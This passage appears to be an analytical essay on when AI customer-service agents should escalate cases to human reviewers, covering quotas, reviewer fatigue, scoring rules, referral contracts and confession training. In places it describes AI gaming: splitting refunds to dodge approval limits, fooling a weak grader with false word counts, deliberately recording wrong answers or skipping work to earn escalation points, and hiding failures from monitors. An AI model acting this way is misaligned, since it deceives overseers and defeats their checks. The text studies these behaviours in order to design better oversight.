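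Whether the quota fails in this way depends on who pays for what. A department that pays for staff by the minute has a reason to send routine cases, because people clear them faster than hard ones. A vendor that earns $2 for each case the AI truly solves would instead fill the quota with hard cases, because it loses $1.20 in expected fees by handing over a hard case and $1.98 by handing over a routine one. Without a quota, the same fee gave the vendor a reason to keep every case. Combining the fee with a quota works less well if the vendor is also paid when customers accept a wrong answer, since it would then keep the cases in which customers rarely notice the error.

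A fixed quota also works badly when the number of hard cases changes from month to month. In a month with 1,500 hard cases, a front layer that escalates only the required 1,000 handles the other 500 itself and gets 200 wrong. Those errors cost $8,000, while reviewing the 500 cases would have cost $4,000. In a month with only 500 hard cases, the front layer has to escalate 500 routine ones as well, and the firm pays $4,000 to catch about five errors that would have cost $200 in total. The quota is right only in a month with about 1,000 hard cases.

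### Reviewers who tire

The example has assumed so far that people always get a case right. That is doubtful when their job is to approve or reject a long series of AI decisions, because each extra case may leave them less attentive to the others. Let n be the number of cases they receive, q(n) the share of the AI's errors they catch, and E the number of errors in their queue. Adding a case with a probability e of being wrong then helps only if:

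e × q(n) > E × (fall in q caused by one more case)

Suppose the share of errors that the firm's reviewers catch starts at 100 per cent and falls by 5 percentage points for every 1,000 cases they receive. If they get only the 1,000 hard cases, they catch 95 per cent of the 400 errors and miss 20. The 90 errors in the routine cases also get through, for a total of 110. If they get all 10,000 cases, they catch half of the 490 errors and miss 245. Escalating everything costs far more and lets through more than twice as many errors. Adding even one routine case to the hard ones lets more errors through on average, because reviewers catch 0.0095 errors in that case but 0.02 fewer in the others.

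This example shows that the best escalation rate can be below 100 per cent even when reviews cost nothing. It does not show what the best rate is for real reviewers, because the fatigue rate is assumed rather than measured.

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask for permission before running a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

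Anthropic published these figures to support replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers also had less at stake than developers working on their own code, and those who got through 50 requests may have been approving quickly from the start. Even so, reviewers who had barely begun caught only 17 per cent, which fatigue can't explain. Cutting the number of requests would therefore probably not be enough to make this kind of review reliable.

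Hospital software has a longer record of the same problem. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed nearly 1.3 million reminders, such as those for overdue vaccinations, shown to 112 primary-care clinicians. With each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians became 30 per cent less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance fell by another 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient.

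But clinicians who saw more patients did not accept fewer reminders, and acceptance of newly launched reminders didn't decline over the following months. Ancker and colleagues also cite a systematic review that found no link between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode. Their study compares clinicians with one another, so those who got the most reminders may have had more that deserved to be ignored. If the pattern is real, bunched and repetitive alerts reduce acceptance more than total workload does, so filling an escalation quota with near-identical routine cases could lead reviewers to dismiss more of them.

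Padding a queue with routine cases may harm reviewers' judgement in another way. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About one image in 100 showed cancer, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Six of the radiologists later read just the 100 inserted images, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting and missed 12 per cent of the cancers. The second time, they knew they were in an experiment, which may explain some of the difference.

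Errors are much more common at the example firm. The AI would have got 40 per cent of cases wrong in a queue of only hard cases, and about 13 per cent in a queue of 300 hard and 700 routine ones. The effect is therefore probably smaller than in mammography, but it would still work against the quota.

Planting known errors is a better way to keep reviewers alert. Airports use a similar system, which projects fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in one display out of ten. Students found more of the Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and showed them afterwards where it was. When there were two kinds of target, the extra displays mainly helped students find the kind they showed more often. A firm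 that plants only wrong refunds should therefore not expect its reviewers to get better at spotting fraud.

### Crying wolf in bank reporting

Escalating too much can also make each escalation less informative, even if reviewers don't tire. American banks must send the government a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime such as money laundering. The bank acts as the front layer, and the government decides which reports to investigate. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) models what happens when the government fines banks for laundering they failed to report but doesn't penalise needless reports.

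The bank knows more than the government about how suspicious each transaction is. In a simplified version of the model, filing a report costs the bank c, the fine for a missed case is F, and the probability that a transaction is laundering is π. The bank saves money by reporting when π × F > c, or:

report when π > c/F

If a report costs $100, a fine of $1,000 leads the bank to report transactions with more than a 10 per cent chance of being laundering. A fine of $1 million lowers that threshold to 0.01 per cent. Without a fine, the bank has no reason to report anything. But as the fine rises, the bank also reports transactions that are less likely to be laundering, and the government finds it harder to pick out the important ones. In the extreme case, the bank reports everything and its reports carry no information. Takáts suggests lower fines and a fee for each report.

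The example firm could produce the same result by penalising its front layer for missed errors. If the front layer pays $8 for each escalation and $40 for each missed error, it escalates only hard cases, 40 per cent of which the AI would have got wrong. If the error penalty exceeds $800, it escalates routine cases too, because a 1 per cent chance of losing $800 costs $8 on average, as much as an escalation. With every case escalated, the share that the AI would have got wrong drops to 4.9 per cent, and reviewers can no longer use escalations to identify the cases that need care.

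Financial institutions filed 4.7 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025). That total alone doesn't prove that banks are reporting too much. Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations* reports that in nearly 80 per cent of the US tax authority's criminal investigations, the main subject was associated with such reports. But this figure doesn't measure the share of reports worth investigating, which is what the model concerns. If banks reported every customer, the figure would reach 100 per cent and the reports would be useless for choosing whom to investigate.

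### Lists of cases that a person must see

A must-escalate list doesn't depend on the front layer's judgement of how hard a case is. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as payments, unusual behaviour, and anything users add themselves. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* has a similar list that includes cancelled orders and large refunds. It also recommends handing over after repeated failures, such as when an agent still can't work out what a customer wants.

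The threshold rule shows why such categories deserve special treatment. If a wrong refund would cost the example firm $4,000 and a review costs $8, the threshold is 1 - 8/4,000 = 0.998. The front layer would have to distinguish a 99.8 per cent chance of being right from a 99 per cent chance, and overconfident agents can't estimate their accuracy nearly that precisely. Sending every such refund to a person avoids the problem. OpenAI advises doing this "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows". For these refunds, it would take about 1,500 checks without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 0.2 per cent.

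A front layer can evade a list of cases that must be escalated by changing how a case is labelled. If refunds above $500 need approval, for example, an agent might pay $900 in two instalments. American cash-reporting rules address this kind of splitting by adding up a customer's transactions over a business day. IMDA recommends enforcing limits in the tools an agent uses instead of relying on the agent's instructions, so the refund system should refuse the second payment until a person approves it.

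Lists also go out of date. American financial institutions have no choice but to report every cash transaction above $10,000, a limit the US Treasury set in 1972 and has never adjusted for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an adjusted limit would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of reports by at least 90 per cent a year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies used the government's main portal to look at about 5.4 per cent of the reports filed between 2014 and 2023.

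If a list is too long, people find ways around it. Anthropic found that 25 per cent of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off. Users approved 97 per cent of individual requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval. This suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones. The comparison doesn't measure how many errors they caught, because a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does.

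### Choosing between a floor, a ceiling and a list

A list is the better rule when errors are expensive and a computer can recognise the category without relying on the front layer. It doesn't help with ordinary hard cases, such as a confusing $40 dispute, which still depend on the escalation threshold.

A ceiling on escalations makes sense when reviewers cannot handle more cases, or when more cases would make them miss too much. It becomes dangerous when management treats the number of staff as fixed. U.S. Bank did so for years, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), a ruling by the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The bank limited the number of alerts from its monitoring software to suit a team of about 30 investigators. Staff regularly tested transactions just below the cut-off, and in November 2011 they concluded that half of those tested over the previous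 year had led to suspicious activity reports. The bank kept the limits and stopped the tests in April 2012.

A later review of part of the period led the bank to file 1,528 late reports, covering more than $318 million in suspicious activity that it had missed by suppressing alerts. FinCEN also fined the bank's former chief operational risk officer $450,000. Cases just below a cut-off are more suspicious than most of those further down, so the 50 per cent figure doesn't apply to everything the bank left unchecked, but it was still ample evidence that the limit was too low. Any firm with such a limit needs this kind of test, and someone outside the department that pays the reviewers should decide how to act on the results.

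A floor on escalations is most useful early in a deployment, when nobody knows which cases the AI gets wrong, or when a firm would struggle to replace its reviewers. Even then, the firm would do better to set a minimum number of reviewers than a minimum number of escalations. If the example firm kept ten reviewers but its front layer sent them only 300 cases, they would have time to check 700 contained cases chosen at random. They would find about 27 errors, compared with seven if the front layer filled the same hours with routine cases. The firm would also learn the error rate among contained cases.

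## Rewarding correct escalation

Quotas and must-escalate lists do not determine whether an ordinary hard case should be escalated. A firm can leave that choice to the front layer if its scoring awards the most points for escalating exactly the cases below the threshold.

### A score with three outcomes

Suppose the front layer earns 1 point for keeping a case and getting it right, loses k points for keeping a case and getting it wrong, and earns e points for an escalation, where e can be negative. If its probability of being right is p, keeping the case earns p - k × (1 - p) points on average. Escalating earns more when e is greater than that, which rearranges to:

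escalate when p < (e + k) / (1 + k)

With k = 4 and e = 0, the threshold is 4/5 = 0.8, the same as the example firm's. This score is the firm's own costs converted to points at $8 a point. An escalation costs the firm $8 more than a correct answer, so it scores 1 point less, and an error costs $40 more, so it scores 5 points less. The table shows the points each policy earns on 10,000 cases for four values of e.

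| Policy | e = 0 | e = -1 | e = -2 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate everything | 0 | -10,000 | -20,000 | 10,000 |
| Escalate every hard case | 8,550 | 7,550 | 6,550 | 9,550 |
| Meet a 97% containment target | 7,850 | 7,550 | 7,250 | 8,150 |
| Escalate nothing | 7,550 | 7,550 | 7,550 | 7,550 |

When e is 0, the policies rank in the same order as on total cost. A penalty of 1 point lowers the threshold to 0.6, which is the AI's chance of getting a hard case right, so the last three policies tie. Under any larger penalty, the front layer does best by keeping every hard case. If e is above 0.95, it does best by escalating the routine cases as well.

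The example firm could therefore set e anywhere between -1 and 0.95 and get the right decisions, but only because its cases are either very easy or very hard. The AI should escalate a case it has a 75 per cent chance of getting right, but a half-point penalty for escalating is enough to make it keep the case.

A small penalty for escalating is sometimes correct. If reviewers are right 95 per cent of the time, Shaikh's version of the threshold is 0.75, or e = -0.25. A penalty of a full point would be right only if reviewers got one case in five wrong. With human staff, even a justified penalty may discourage escalation too much, since Hathaway and colleagues found that people transferred less than the penalty warranted.

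### Paying gatekeepers to refer

Economists have studied a similar problem with gatekeepers such as family doctors, who decide whether a patient sees a specialist. Shumsky and Pinker (2003), in *Gatekeepers and Referrals in Services*, model a gatekeeper who is less likely to succeed as problems become more complex. The firm can work out the best referral rate, but only the gatekeeper knows how hard each problem is and how likely they are to solve it. A bonus based on the referral rate alone does not always produce the best result. A gatekeeper could, for instance, hit the target rate while serving too few customers, so the firm may also need to pay for the number served.

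The right referral rate also depends on the AI's ability. The example firm's AI should refer 10 per cent of its cases before the upgrade and none after it, so a bonus for referring 10 per cent would be a mistake once the AI is upgraded. Shumsky and Pinker show that a firm with two types of gatekeeper can offer a separate contract for each type or a single contract that works for both. The three-outcome score is a contract of the second kind, because the same k and e lead the old AI to escalate hard cases and the upgraded AI to keep them.

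Making gatekeepers pay for referrals can discourage worthwhile ones. *Health Service Gatekeepers* (Malcomson, 2003) considers doctors who pay for specialist treatment from their own budgets, as some British general practitioners did in the 1990s. When these doctors have some idea of the cost before they investigate further, they look too hard for reasons not to refer, and so refer too few patients, because they keep the savings but do not receive the benefit of the treatment. A department that pays for reviewers but not for errors has much the same incentive.

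A firm could pay its vendor a flat fee for each escalation. A vendor that earns $2 per correct resolution gives up $1.20 by escalating a hard case and $1.98 by escalating a routine one, so a fee of $1.50 would lead it to escalate only the hard cases. Garicano and Santos explain in *Referrals* when a flat fee fails. In their example, a lawyer finds that an injury claim needs more trial experience than he has. The claims he most ought to refer are also the most valuable ones to keep, so any flat fee high enough to make him refer those would make him refer the small ones too.

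A vendor that charged $2 for a simple case and $10 for a complicated one would face the lawyer's choice. Keeping a hard case would earn it 0.6 × $10 = $6, so a fee for escalating would have to exceed $6 to make it hand that case over, and a fee that high would make it hand over the routine cases too. The three-outcome score avoids this because its penalty for errors makes hard cases the least attractive to keep.

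Garicano and Santos suggest sharing the income from a case instead, but the person who receives the case then has less reason to work hard on it. In a partnership, the parties agree in advance who takes which cases and how they divide the revenue. This reduces the temptation to hold on to cases but weakens effort on every case. Zendesk's newer plan has a similar trade-off. The vendor loses nothing by escalating, but it gains less from improving its AI.

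A vendor's reputation probably can't replace a good contract. *Strategic Referrals among Experts* (2025) models an expert who loses today's fee by referring a badly matched problem but attracts more customers later. The later gain is generally too small to make experts refer problems when they should.

*Contracts for Healthcare Referral Services* (Adida and Bravo, 2019) models a primary-care organisation that refers patients to a provider and bears the follow-up costs if treatment fails. When it pays the provider a fee for each service, neither side makes the right amount of effort. Penalising the provider for failures can generally correct this, although the procedures where the penalty most helps the two organisations are not necessarily those where it most helps patients. The penalty serves the same purpose as k. It works in their model because the primary-care organisation learns of failures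 through its follow-up costs, whereas a customer who accepts a wrong answer may never come back, so the failure may go unnoticed.

### Stating the score in the prompt

The simplest way to apply the score to a language model is to tell the model about it. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t, give no points for "I don't know" and deduct t/(1 - t) points for a wrong answer. For a target of 0.8, the deduction is 4, as in the example. Tests so far suggest that models may not change their behaviour much when given such a rule.

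Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the stated penalty for an error from 0.1 to 100 points. At 100, a model should answer only when it is at least 99 per cent sure, but the models still answered almost every question. When the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using each model's reported confidence, all ten models scored better on a set of very difficult questions. Because that confidence was inflated, all ten still scored below the zero they would have got by never answering.

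A prompt can also make a model abstain more often without improving its decisions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. With a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased the rate, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points. In a separate test, the models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave them the probability that their answer was correct. A firm that judged a new prompt by its escalation rate could easily mistake more abstentions for better decisions.

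Models also differ widely in how readily they escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that eight models' implicit confidence thresholds for acting without escalating ranged from about 53 per cent to over 100 per cent. A model at the top of that range would tend to escalate even when it was certain to be right. Replacing one model with another could therefore turn too few escalations into too many, even with the same prompt. Stating the costs mainly helped models that reason before they answer. Fine-tuning on worked reasoning about those costs was more dependable, but accuracy fell to about 84 per cent when the researchers removed the signal of the model's own accuracy. A firm can supply such a signal only if it has measured the model's accuracy on similar cases.

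### Training on the score

Training should work better than instructions, but an earlier attempt to train one model to follow different targets failed. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to a detail of GRPO, a common training method. The model answers each question several times, and GRPO reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. It also divides each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores in the group.

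This division can remove the effect of the penalty's size. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores -1, the average is 0 and the spread is 1, so the training signals are +1 and -1. If a wrong answer scores -9 instead, the average is -4 and the spread is 5, but the signals are still +1 and -1. The penalty's size affects the signals only when a group contains a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention, and He and colleagues found that such groups were rare. A developer could therefore set k to 4 and train a model that behaves as if k were 1.

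He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the largest penalties, which otherwise make training unstable. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which their 4-billion-parameter model abstained rose from about 19 to 49 per cent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 per cent. The model clearly responded to the target, but its accuracy at the highest setting was still well short of 90 per cent.

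Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate program to decide which of its answers to release. Garicano and Santos mention a human version, in which one worker only diagnoses and distributes cases. That worker has no reason to keep a case, but the firm has to pay someone who produces nothing. A program can do this job at little cost.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two approaches using a score equivalent to the three-outcome one. Training the model itself with reinforcement learning on a small training budget brought no consistent gain. The separate selector did better than a filter based on the model's own confidence. On one set of trivia questions, the selector released answers to 30.9 per cent of them, compared with 20.2 per cent for the filter, and 14.5 per cent of the released answers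 were wrong, compared with 23.0 per cent. The selector scored worse than never answering when it was used without adjustment on a second set of questions. A firm should therefore retest a selector whenever the firm's mix of cases changes.

### Rewarding useful questions

An agent often needs one missing fact from a person, not a complete handover. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* includes an experiment that rewarded an agent for asking about gaps people had planted in its tasks. The agent, a 32-billion-parameter model, earned 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end, it earned up to 1 more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. It earned nothing for completing the task.

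The researchers trained it in separate runs on 120 database query tasks and 120 software change tasks, then tested it on 30 new tasks per domain. The table shows the *HiL Bench* results for training and testing in the same domain, including Ask-F1, the benchmark's score for good questioning.

| Measure | Database, before | Database, after | Software, before | Software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
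| Ask-F1 | 18% | 46% | 4% | 21% |
| Tasks solved within three attempts | 11% | 24% | 1% | 7% |

The agent solved more tasks even though it was not rewarded for solving them, which is good evidence that poor questioning had been holding it back. However, there were only 30 tasks, so the rise from 11 to 24 per cent means about four more solved. Training in one domain also improved questioning in the other, though by less. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the experiment, calls this the most important finding and concludes that the model learned to recognise uncertainty it could not resolve. But the model may have learned something simpler, such as asking more often and more specifically, which would also help in both domains.

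The size of the reward leaves room for needless questions. In a task with four gaps, finding a new one earns 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, while a wasted question costs 0.1. If x is the chance that a question finds a new gap, asking pays when:

0.55 × x > 0.1 × (1 - x), or x > 0.15

The agent can therefore gain from asking questions even if five out of six are useless. That may suit a benchmark where the model began by asking too little, but it would exhaust a real colleague. If the penalty for a useless question were raised to 0.55, half the questions would have to be useful for the agent to break even.

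Every task in the benchmark also had at least three gaps, so the agent never faced a task that required no questions. At the example firm, nine in ten cases are routine, and an agent that always asked something would send people thousands of needless questions a month. Its training therefore needs tasks without gaps as well as tasks with them.

### Rewarding an honest report

A front layer that has kept a case can still admit afterwards that something went wrong. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train a model to do this. After its main answer, the model writes a "confession" that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow, whether it followed each one, and any uncertainties. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. By contrast, Google accidentally penalized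 written reasoning.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of all runs, including those in which it behaved well. If it misbehaved in 40 per cent of runs, for example, about one failure in nine would have gone unreported.

In another experiment, the model had to write sentences of fixed lengths, which were scored by a weak grader that was bad at counting. The model learned to label each sentence with the required number of words, whatever the actual number, and the grader accepted the labels. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet they became more honest as training went on, until the model reported nearly every failure.

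Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, suggest why a model might confess to cheating. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Lying in the confession may also work half the time. But the model can easily show how it cheated, and if the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, honesty earns more reward. The argument is weaker for failures that the model cannot easily demonstrate.

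Their follow-up tests had mixed results. After a newer round of training, the model was more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction, where before it had often said it was unsure. It appeared to get worse on a test of deliberate underperformance, mostly in borderline cases where it admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why. In many comparisons, a monitor that read the confessions did worse than one that read the model's reasoning, though in some cases confessions improved detection. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly about the rules it is asked about but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

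The method trains the same model that does the work, which could affect the model's performance. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a separate add-on that is inactive while the main model writes its answer.

Confessions could help a front layer most with problems that it noticed and ignored. A firm could request a report on every contained case and send any admitted doubts to a person before the customer acts on the answer. It would have to leave these late escalations out of any containment score, or the vendor would have a reason to train the model not to admit doubts. Confessions would do much less about confident mistakes, such as a bot wrongly concluding that the refund deadline has passed. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, for example when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed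 its error.

### Knowing which escalations were needed

Applying the three-outcome score requires knowing whether the front layer was right about the cases it kept. In training, developers can use questions with known answers or deliberately planted gaps. In live service, the firm usually learns the right answer only for the cases it escalates.

The firm might therefore try to grade only the escalated cases. Suppose the front layer records its own answer before each escalation. The firm gives it 4 points if that answer turns out to be wrong, deducts 1 if it was right, and gives nothing for a contained case. If p is the probability that the answer is right, an escalation earns 4 × (1 - p) - p points on average, which is positive when p is below 0.8. This gives the front layer exactly the right incentive without anyone checking the contained cases.

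This works only if the front layer already has a good estimate of p. If it is overconfident about some kind of case, it will keep those cases and never receive the points that would correct it, unless the firm audits or escalates a few of them at random.

The front layer can also make easy cases look hard enough to escalate by recording wrong answers on purpose. At the example firm, honestly escalating the 1,000 hard cases earns 1,000 points a month, while recording wrong answers for all 10,000 cases and escalating every one would earn 40,000. This can happen without anyone planning it, because training can reinforce any behaviour that scores well. The firm can make it harder by having a separate program decide, once the answer is recorded, whether to escalate the case. A deliberately wrong answer might then go to the customer instead of a reviewer.

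A less obvious trick is to do less work. An agent that doesn't look up the customer's order really is unsure what to do, so it is correct to escalate given what it knows. If looking up the order would make a hard case routine, doing so and answering earns the agent 0.95 points more than escalating when e = 0, but only 0.05 more when e = 0.9, which may not make up for the extra steps. A generous reward for escalation therefore weakens the incentive to solve problems, and reviewers should check whether the agent used the information available to it. Moon cites research showing the extreme case in training, where reinforcement learning led a model to abstain every time.

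If the firm keeps the original score, it needs audits to find the errors among contained cases, and the penalty has to allow for the errors that audits miss. Let a be the share of contained cases that people check, and suppose every unchecked case counts as correct. For a wrong answer to cost k points on average, the penalty for each error found must be:

penalty = (k + 1 - a) / a

With k = 4 and 3 per cent of cases checked, that is about 166 points. A vendor that earns $2 for each resolution would have to pay back about $331 for each error the audit found. If reviewers noticed only half the errors in the cases they checked, the figure would roughly double.

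Few vendors would accept such a contract. Malcomson assumes that the largest penalty a payer can impose on a gatekeeper is too small to make random checks worthwhile. In the example, if the contract limits the penalty to $50, the firm has to check about 19 per cent of contained cases. Under its best policy, that is about 1,730 checks a month, costing about $13,800, which is more than the $11,600 the policy itself costs. Model training has no such legal limit, but a 166-point penalty applied to a few cases would bring back the instability that He and colleagues had to remove.

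The firm can cut the cost by checking mainly the contained cases that look hard, provided it can identify them without relying on the front layer's labels. With a $50 penalty, it must still check 19 per cent of those cases, but a vendor that responds to the incentive will contain hardly any hard cases, so there will be few to check. A vendor that can make a hard case look routine in the log would escape most of these checks, so the firm also needs to check a small random sample of the other contained cases.

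Malcomson's own solution relies on the patient, who in his model can ask another doctor for a second opinion if refused a referral. The gatekeeper loses money if the second doctor disagrees. When a referral is clearly worthwhile, the threat of that loss is enough to make the gatekeeper refer, and nobody asks for a second opinion. But this requires the patient to know the symptoms and the likely benefit as well as the gatekeeper does. A customer wrongly told that the refund deadline has passed usually knows less than the firm and has no reason to ask for a second opinion.
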